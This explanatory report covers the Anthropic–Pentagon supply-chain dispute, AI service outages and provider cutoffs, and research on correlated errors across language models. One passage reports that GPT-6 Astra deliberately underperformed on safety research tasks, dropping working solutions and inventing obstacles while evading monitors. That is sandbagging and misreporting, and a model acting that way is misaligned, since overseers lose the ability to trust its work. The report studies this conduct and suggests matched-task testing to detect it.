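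Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing a contract term the government dislikes, even if the term is lawful and applied in good faith. An online software company could "deny" the government a service through the ordinary practice of cutting off customers who don't pay, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gave the example of a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

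As a safeguard against such uses, the statute requires the head of the agency to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the strength of this safeguard depends on how closely courts scrutinise those findings, and the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of Claude's uses one system at a time. Such a review might have shown that a model summarising maintenance records posed no identifiable danger. It would also have taken time, and the war with Iran had begun three days before Hegseth signed the exclusion.

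### Was it punishment or a failed negotiation?

The courts disagreed about supply chain risk because they were interpreting different statutes, but their views on the First Amendment are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between that criticism and the exclusion.

The appeals court had good evidence that the contract mattered. Amodei had called for limits on AI for years without losing the Pentagon's business, and Hegseth's rule on lawful use applied to every AI supplier. If Anthropic had refused the rule without saying anything in public, the Pentagon would probably still have replaced Claude eventually.

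The rest of what Hegseth did is much harder to explain as a contract decision. The Pentagon could protect its own systems without stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude on its civilian airliners. Michael's memo also mentions the press among its reasons, which makes "no causal connection" hard to accept for the wider dispute. Most plausibly, Anthropic lost its place in military systems because the negotiation failed, and anger at its public statements made the penalty much larger.

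On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also says the Pentagon bypassed the law's notice and response protections. The majority treated this as harmless because a reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is troubling because it gives a company the least protection when the official deciding its case is already determined to rule against it.

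Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18 the government told the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. That claim is hard to believe, because the ruling could apply to any supplier able to update its software.

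By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but to judge how likely it is to do so, we would also need to know how many it let stand. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says rehearing is generally unlikely but thinks the dissent and the conflict with California make it more likely here.

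### Who should have the last word?

The best reason for the government to decide is that it is accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a war, and a court can try an officer who breaks the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being wrong about surveillance or weapons. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but worries about the uncertainty created when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

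That concern is reasonable even if the supplier never interferes. A planner who thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will refuse during an attack has to prepare a backup. If five suppliers each impose different limits, she also has to remember which model she may use for what. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, according to Parloff (2026), the government raised a related worry about hidden restrictions that reflect a company's private morality.

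The argument from democracy is weaker when the public can't see what the government is doing, because voters can hardly punish officials for decisions they never hear about. The officials who decide what counts as lawful surveillance often work in secret, and the Pentagon has not published its AI contracts or its inquiry into the Minab school strike. A supplier's refusal to take part in a policy also isn't a veto if the government can carry out the policy without that supplier.

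A company's right to decline is easiest to defend when it says its product isn't safe for the job. If a manufacturer warns that a helicopter can't fly above 15,000 feet, a general who disagrees can test it or buy another, but he shouldn't make the manufacturer certify that it can. Amodei similarly said that Anthropic based its proposals on how its models behave and fail. Companies are also ordinarily free to refuse on moral grounds, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that the Constitution protects a model's safeguards as design choices.

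The helicopter comparison works less well once the military has built its operations around the product. If a company then objects to a new use in the middle of a war, the government may have nothing to replace the model, whereas a company that declines a contract takes away nothing the government already had. Anthropic reduced this problem by offering to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's limits for about two years, and it was the Pentagon that asked to change the terms.

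Warren wants Congress to hold the government to stricter limits. She argues that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to abuses of civil liberties and harm to civilians, because the law has so many gaps. Anthropic's complaint that existing law never anticipated AI surveillance leads to much the same conclusion. Members of Congress are elected, they can hold hearings on both sides' evidence, and their rules would apply to every supplier. On surveillance this is the most convincing of the three positions, because neither a company nor the agency doing the surveillance should settle a question of citizens' rights alone. But Congress is slow and models change every few months, so a detailed law about their reliability could be out of date before it took effect.

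### One supplier or several

The government's case is strongest when it has only one supplier. If Claude is the only suitable model and Anthropic forbids a use, the government can't use AI for that purpose, whatever the country's elected leaders want. The Pentagon was close to this situation on its classified networks in February 2026. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also makes most sense in this situation, because the government has little reason to compel a company it can easily replace.

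Hegseth's argument assumed that Claude was easy to replace. If many other vendors would accept his terms, as he told Amodei, then Anthropic had no veto because he could simply stop buying from it. The October replacement showed that he was right in the longer term, but he was wrong for the first few months, when the alternatives were not ready for the work in Iran. A supplier's refusal can therefore be close to a veto at first and become a minor inconvenience once a replacement is ready.

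Having more suppliers makes it more acceptable for one of them to refuse, but it also makes the refusal less effective. Suppose each provider has an even chance of refusing a certain use and decides independently. A single provider would block the use half the time. With four, as the Pentagon had under contract in July 2025, all would have to refuse:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

In practice, each provider's decision depends partly on what its competitors do. Once a competitor accepts the work, refusing it costs a company money and prevents nothing. Employees and customers do exert some pressure to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, and some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal, according to Harris and Cho. But the Pentagon needs only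 one adequate supplier to agree. It could also use an open-weight model and retrain it to refuse less, without asking the developer.

Company limits are therefore a poor long-term protection against surveillance. They can delay a use and draw attention to it, as Anthropic's did, but only a law can stop the Pentagon from making the same request to another company.

Refusing the government could also cost a provider far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic could earn at most $100 million a year from its two-year Pentagon agreement, a small part of its revenue. But it told the California court that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would have been 20 times the most it could earn from the contract in a year.

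Lin's ruling limits what a company loses by refusing a military use, because it stops the Pentagon from cutting off the company's unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the company's model in military work. Anthropic could afford that risk, but a start-up that earns most of its income from defense probably couldn't, even if it had better evidence that its model was unsafe.

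### Rules that would apply to every provider

Hegseth's January order settles the question inside the Pentagon, but a later secretary could withdraw it as easily as he issued it. The order also doesn't specify what a supplier must do when a model refuses a request because of its training. A clause promising "any lawful use" might only bar a company from objecting, or it might require the company to deliver a model that complies. The second requirement would be much harder to meet, because no developer can guarantee how a model will respond to every prompt.

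A more useful procurement clause would require the provider to list the kinds of requests it has trained the model to refuse, and to describe any changes before delivering a new version. The Pentagon could then test those refusals on realistic work and decide whether to buy. This would reduce much of the fear of hidden restrictions without requiring the two sides to agree about surveillance. The clause could also name an official to rule on disputed uses in advance, so nobody has to call the company during an attack.

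A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, The Vanguard USA noted. The reports could show how often models fail or refuse requests, but they would not limit how the Pentagon may use the models. Congress could set those limits by, for example, requiring a person to approve each lethal strike, or a warrant before an agency uses AI to analyse bulk data it has bought about Americans. It could also amend section 4713 to cover only deceptive or hostile manipulation, which would adopt Henderson's view whatever the full court decides.

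Even a simple ban on autonomous weapons would need careful drafting. Navy ships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. A law that required human approval for every shot would prohibit this automatic fire, but a law that exempted all "defensive" systems might let the Pentagon put a language model in charge of an armed drone guarding a base, where it may have to tell an attacker from a lost driver.

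## What happens when a service fails, changes or is withdrawn?

The Pentagon had seven months to replace Claude and could keep using it in the meantime. Customers who reach a model over the internet usually get much less warning. The service can fail for an afternoon, or the provider can alter the model, retire it or close the customer's account.

### Outages

On the night of October 19, 2025, a database fault at Amazon Web Services' data centers in northern Virginia caused one of the longest recent failures, disrupting customers for 14 hours and 32 minutes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many other AWS services rely on this database and look up its address in a directory. Two copies of the program that updates the directory were running at once. The slower copy replaced the current entry with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the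 old entry as out of date. This left the directory with no address for the database, and engineers had to restore it by hand.

Customers could reach the database again in under three hours, about a fifth of the outage's total length. Most of the disruption came afterwards, as AWS worked through the backlog. Its server management system had so many tasks waiting that they expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones until late afternoon on the East Coast. An insurer that adds servers each morning to process claims could have fallen behind even if its AI provider was working normally. Heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the failure also took down the messaging service Signal for hours.

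A month later, on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare had an outage. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and Cloudflare's software crashed when it tried to load the file. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the trouble began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 and everything worked normally by 17:06. ChatGPT was among the affected services, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* (2025). OpenAI's models may have been running normally, but many requests couldn't reach them. Most Cloudflare customers also couldn't log in to its control panel, which made it harder to send their traffic another way.

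The providers had long outages in 2026. On July 23, some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API got errors over a period of 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure supplier, which wrongly removed network routes during routine maintenance. The supplier's automatic defences against attacks then blocked legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of errors. A week earlier, several Claude models had produced errors for 3 hours and 45 minutes, mostly in the first hour, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). An August incident with Claude lasted over seven hours, though the log in Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026) classes it as minor.

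On September 3, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Outages are common, but all three going down at once is unusual (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Grok was down for three and a half hours after a failure at a Memphis data center run by SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. The company apologised to its "compute partners" as well as its users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic, one of those partners, rents all the computing power at Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

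Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's and lasted almost three hours. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. Given the timing and the shared city, a problem in Memphis is the most likely cause of both failures, but neither company has confirmed this. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later and that the company attributed it to a routing error that took about half an hour to fix. A second round of errors followed. Some people suggested that users leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro, but a routing error can occur without extra traffic.

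The failures also spread to products built on these models. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, attributed the tool's problems that day to Grok and Claude. Users sent the tracking site Downdetector more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Such counts are only a rough guide to who lost service. According to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, an incident on December 1 affected only developers' usage reports, yet over 80% of the complaints were about ChatGPT, which was working.

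Government users of the online service share these problems. Two incidents in the week of President Trump's order against Anthropic also affected Claude for Government. The first, on February 23, lasted about an hour and a half, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), but it was over before 5 a.m. in Washington. The second, on February 25, lasted only 22 minutes, but Anthropic began investigating it at 2:15 p.m., so it may have interrupted more federal employees.

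The Pentagon dispute may have contributed to an outage. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app store as the dispute became public, and on March 2 its apps failed for two to three hours, which Anthropic blamed on "unprecedented demand". International Business Times' *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026) reported that the API for businesses kept working throughout, although it also mentioned errors in some API functions.

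### How much downtime is normal?

Providers and cloud companies describe reliability as the percentage of time a service is available. A year has 8,760 hours, so two common targets allow:

0.5% × 8,760 = 43.8 hours of downtime a year at 99.5% availability

0.1% × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours of downtime a year at 99.9% availability

The AWS failure alone lasted longer than the total downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. OpenAI's failure on July 23 would have used up about three quarters of that allowance if every request had failed. If only one request in five failed, a measure based on failed requests would count it as about 1.3 hours of downtime. OpenAI warns on its status page (*Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex*, 2026) that its availability figures are averages and that a customer's own may differ. An insurer whose requests all went through the failed region could lose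 most of a working day while the published average barely changed.

Small incidents are frequent. The tracker IsDown counted 45 at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October, with a median length of just under two hours, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. If they also averaged two hours and never overlapped, some part of OpenAI's service was faulty about 4% of the time. Most of the incidents affected only some features or users, so a service can have this many and still report high availability.

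Paying for priority processing doesn't always prevent delays. OpenAI (2026) reported that on June 2, customers who had paid for it got slow responses along with everyone else. Codex also rejected valid requests with an error code that normally means the customer has sent too many. A programmer who saw this error could have wasted time looking for a fault in their own software.

### Retired models and silent changes

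Old models occupy chips that a provider could use for newer ones, so providers eventually retire them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025. In April it gave them three months' notice that it would remove the model from its API, and it did so on July 14. A bank that needed 800 person-days to adapt its automated tasks would have had to assign about 12 people to finish in time. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, without giving users similar notice. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after many of them complained.

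A model can also get worse while its name stays the same, which is less obvious than a retirement. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described bugs that had degraded Claude's answers that August and September. The first, which appeared on August 5, sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work. It initially affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4. It had missed the decline in its own tests, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

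In that case users noticed, and their complaints helped Anthropic find the bugs. A decline limited to one kind of work is harder to spot. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it drop solutions that worked and make up obstacles. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap.

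The decline was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. For many of these tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. A customer who is refused can reword the request or use another model, but has no reason to do either after getting a poor answer that looks like an honest attempt. OpenAI's own monitors mostly failed to detect the problem.

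An ordinary customer would struggle to detect a gap of this size. Suppose a company gave the model 100 items of each kind, and it got 10 right in one group and 16 in the other. Even if the model were equally good at both, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Most companies would never run the comparison, because they would see only the weaker results and conclude that the work was hard.

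OpenAI's evidence concerns safety research, and no public evidence shows that Astra holds back on insurance claims or intelligence reports. But military work raises ethical questions too, so the Pentagon has more reason than an insurer to check for this.

### Prices and usage caps

A provider can also keep the same service running and charge more for it. Federal agencies are already facing this as usage-based charges replace their $1 deals. Companies can face it when a new model replaces a cheaper one. In November 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Haiku at four times the price of the previous Haiku, though it soon cut the price by a fifth. Customers could keep using the older model only until Anthropic retired it.

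When chips are scarce, providers often limit use. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, mainly because of heavy use of Claude Code, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Those subscribers were probably the ones who relied on Claude most. Providers can raise limits when they get more computing power. Anthropic said its deal for the Memphis data center would let it do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

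A usage cap can also stop work because of a fault. IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026) reports that a fault on March 6, 2026, used up Codex users' allowances too quickly for six and a half hours, so some hit their limits early. For them, the effect was much the same as an outage.

### When a provider cuts off a customer

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Seven weeks earlier, the Guardian and two partner outlets had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's data. The company objected to mass surveillance of civilians and continued to provide other services to the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings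 elsewhere within days of the August article. The reporting had in effect given the unit notice, which made the withdrawal less disruptive but also less effective.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to Varun Mohan, chief executive of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies, but not enough, and it stopped offering the models to free users unless they used their own Anthropic accounts. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The OpenAI deal collapsed, and Windsurf regained access in July under a different buyer.

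Windsurf's users lost access to the models through no fault of their own, because the company might change owners. Few customers would think to check for that risk when choosing a coding tool.

A provider can also withhold a model from the start. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies and organisations, because attackers could have misused the model's ability to find security flaws. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left other firms waiting for a tool that some of their competitors already had. A government decision can end access too, as it did in June when Anthropic switched off its two top models for everyone.

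Anthropic faces a similar risk as a customer. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX stock filing quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. If Anthropic lost that capacity and couldn't replace it within three months, its customers might face tighter usage limits or slower service.

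### Could a provider run out of money?

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in late 2026. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic nevertheless raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4, Fortune reported. A company keeps the money it has already raised if its share price falls, but selling more shares becomes less attractive, which matters most if the company still spends more than it earns.

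Anthropic's current losses are small for its size. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about 3 cents per dollar, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The much larger net losses in the headlines come mostly from an accounting charge. The estimated value of financing that can convert into shares rose with Anthropic's valuation, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but the company didn't spend that money.

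Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a bigger danger. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. At the latest quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by a third to cover these commitments alone, before salaries. That is quite possible, since revenue grew by almost half in a single quarter. But customers could make it harder by leaving, and many of the largest have no long-term contracts, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported.

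Anthropic seems unlikely to shut down suddenly in the near future, since it had large cash reserves even before it sold the new shares. A provider short of money would more likely raise prices, tighten usage caps and retire models that cost a lot to run, and customers would feel those changes long before any bankruptcy.

### Which of these threaten a classified copy?

A copy of a model on a classified network would have kept working through the September 3 outages, because its users' prompts don't go to the provider. Cloudflare's failure would not have stopped it either. The AWS failure in Virginia could not have spread directly to secret work, which runs on separate machines. But the Pentagon expects its secure cloud services to be close copies of the commercial ones, so they may contain the same hidden defects, and a similar sequence of events could cause a separate failure there.

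The provider can't retire an installed copy or swap it for another model without the Pentagon's involvement, but it can ask for more money when the contract comes up for renewal. Answer quality can also change even if the weights don't. Anthropic's 2025 bugs were in the systems that ran Claude, and a cloud company or integrator could introduce similar ones on a classified network. Usage caps may matter there too, because the Pentagon is short of secure computing power and can't use ordinary data centers for extra capacity when demand rises.

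Anthropic cut off Windsurf in five days, but it could not have done the same to a classified copy of its model. The developer's bankruptcy would not stop such a copy either. The Microsoft case is more relevant than the Windsurf one, because Microsoft ran the servers. A cloud company that hosts a classified model could technically shut it down, although its contract and the government's emergency powers would give it strong reasons not to.

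Covert underperformance is the one problem here that isolation makes worse. If training produced the behaviour, it comes with the weights, and the developer can't see the answers that might reveal it. The Pentagon's own tests of new versions might miss it too, because deliberate underperformance could look like a lack of ability if the tests use only targeting tasks. OpenAI found the gap by giving its model matched tasks with different stated purposes. The Pentagon could do the same by asking a model to summarise the same forty reports, once to plan a relief shipment and once to plan a strike, and checking whether the second summary leaves more out.

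## Does using several providers remove the risk?

A second provider helps most when the problem is limited to one company. If a provider quarrels with the Pentagon, has an outage or falls behind its rivals, a customer with another approved and tested model can keep working, however similar the two models are.

Similarity between models matters much more when a model is wrong. An analyst might ask ChatGPT to check a summary that Claude wrote, but the check is worth little if both models misread the same intercept. The same attack may also work on both. Two models can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier, which may be why Claude and Grok went down within minutes of each other on September 3.

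### How often do two models fail together?

Suppose each of two models gets 2% of its answers wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

Now assume that 30% of each model's failures have a common cause that makes both fail at once, such as a false claim that both learned from the same websites. The other 70% are still unrelated:

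0.3 × 0.02 + (0.7 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.62%

Joint failures are now about 15 times as common. The 30% is only an assumption, but it shows that a modest overlap removes much of the benefit of a second model.

If an insurer ran 10,000 claims through both models, each would get about 200 wrong. Both would be wrong on about 62 claims, compared with 4 if their mistakes were unrelated. The second model is still useful, because staff who examine the roughly 276 claims where the models disagree could catch the other 138 of the first model's mistakes.

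A third model adds very little protection if it shares the common cause. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.60%, nearly all of it from the common cause. Voting can even make things worse. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models groups of AI agents with a common-cause fraction like this one, and attributes most failures on its harder tasks to two weaker agents being wrong together and outvoting the strongest.

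### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software safer is to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions and take a vote among their outputs. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

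In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told to work alone, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases.

 The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson reported implies that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

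Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of the two. Students at different universities made the same errors, so having separate teachers and classmates did not prevent them. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single problem, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

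Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the trial cases. These failed together on 429 of the million cases, against about 115 expected by chance. The most common error was again geometric, with many programs drawing the wrong circle around three points.

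Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Voting did not correct the shared error, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Testing can't easily prove that two systems fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. For example, to be 95% confident that two systems fail together less than once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million cases without a joint failure.

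### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on most of the right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

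Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often easier to mistake for the right one, for people as well as models. But that doesn't explain why the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points.

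Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option another 0.3% of the time. If they actually give the same answer 88% of the time, their similarity is (88 − 81.3) ÷ (100 − 81.3), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

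Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. They also had nine models mark other models' responses without an answer key, and the nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. An agency that uses one model to check another could therefore get a reassuring result because both models make the same mistakes.

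Both studies used models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by asking them to pick the better of two replies. On 400 pairs of replies, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

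3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Errors in the answer key could account for part of this result. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, and each model actually gets 5% of cases wrong, independently of the others. Each model would then appear wrong about 7.7% of the time, and two models would appear to fail together about five times as often as chance predicts, because the key would mark both wrong when both were right. Hossain and colleagues showed that random errors in the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels had much less effect on their correlation. Errors in the key could also explain some of the earlier studies' finding that more accurate models were more similar.

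Adding weaker open-weight models produced more varied errors but not always better decisions. Six frontier models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

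A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a customer has no sure way to tell which one.

How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task and the scoring. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 questions, while eight other models clustered tightly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 for models from six companies, or 0.21 when scored another way. The earlier example assumed a 30% common cause, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. That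 is within the range of these results, but none of them comes from intelligence reports or insurance claims.

Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation comes from measuring error as the gap between forecast and outcome, because a surprising event makes even careful, independent forecasters miss in the same direction. The stronger evidence of a shared bias is that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Warnings of an attack from all three could therefore seem like independent opinions when they partly reflect the same tendency to overestimate.

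Provider names are a poor guide to which models will differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models using data compression to detect shared patterns in their writing. Excess shared errors were about half as common among the pairs that wrote most differently as among the most similar pairs. A customer could use such a test to choose a backup, although nobody has yet shown that backups chosen this way make a system more reliable.

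### When everyone follows the same ranking

Shared errors can also do harm when separate organisations make their own decisions. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They usually compare it to farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without such a disaster.

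The model has two firms that hire from the same applicants. Suppose there are three applicants, only one of them good, and each firm wants one person. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms take turns, each hiring the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

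If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so one of them gets the good applicant 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgment and picks her over the remaining applicant 70% of the time:

60% + 40% × 70% = 88%

The two firms do better as a pair when both use the less accurate recruiters. But each firm would do better individually with the algorithm, whatever the other used, so both adopt it. This effect depends on the algorithm being only a little better than people. If it ranked the good applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, the firms would find her 90% of the time, and sharing the algorithm would work better than using recruiters.

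Similarly, if two analysts divide up a pile of leads and both follow one model's ranking, the second analyst takes the next name on the same list rather than choosing independently.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues focused on the people whom automated systems assess. If a bank, an insurer and a landlord all use systems built from the same data or model, all three may turn down the same person, a result the researchers call outcome homogenization.

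"Picking on the Same Person" proposed that when decision-makers share components, their outcomes become more alike. Its experiments supported this for shared training data, but the results for shared foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) were mixed.

Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if every firm had picked applicants at random. The comparison with random selection overstates the problem, though, because firms that judge applicants well will also agree about who is unqualified.

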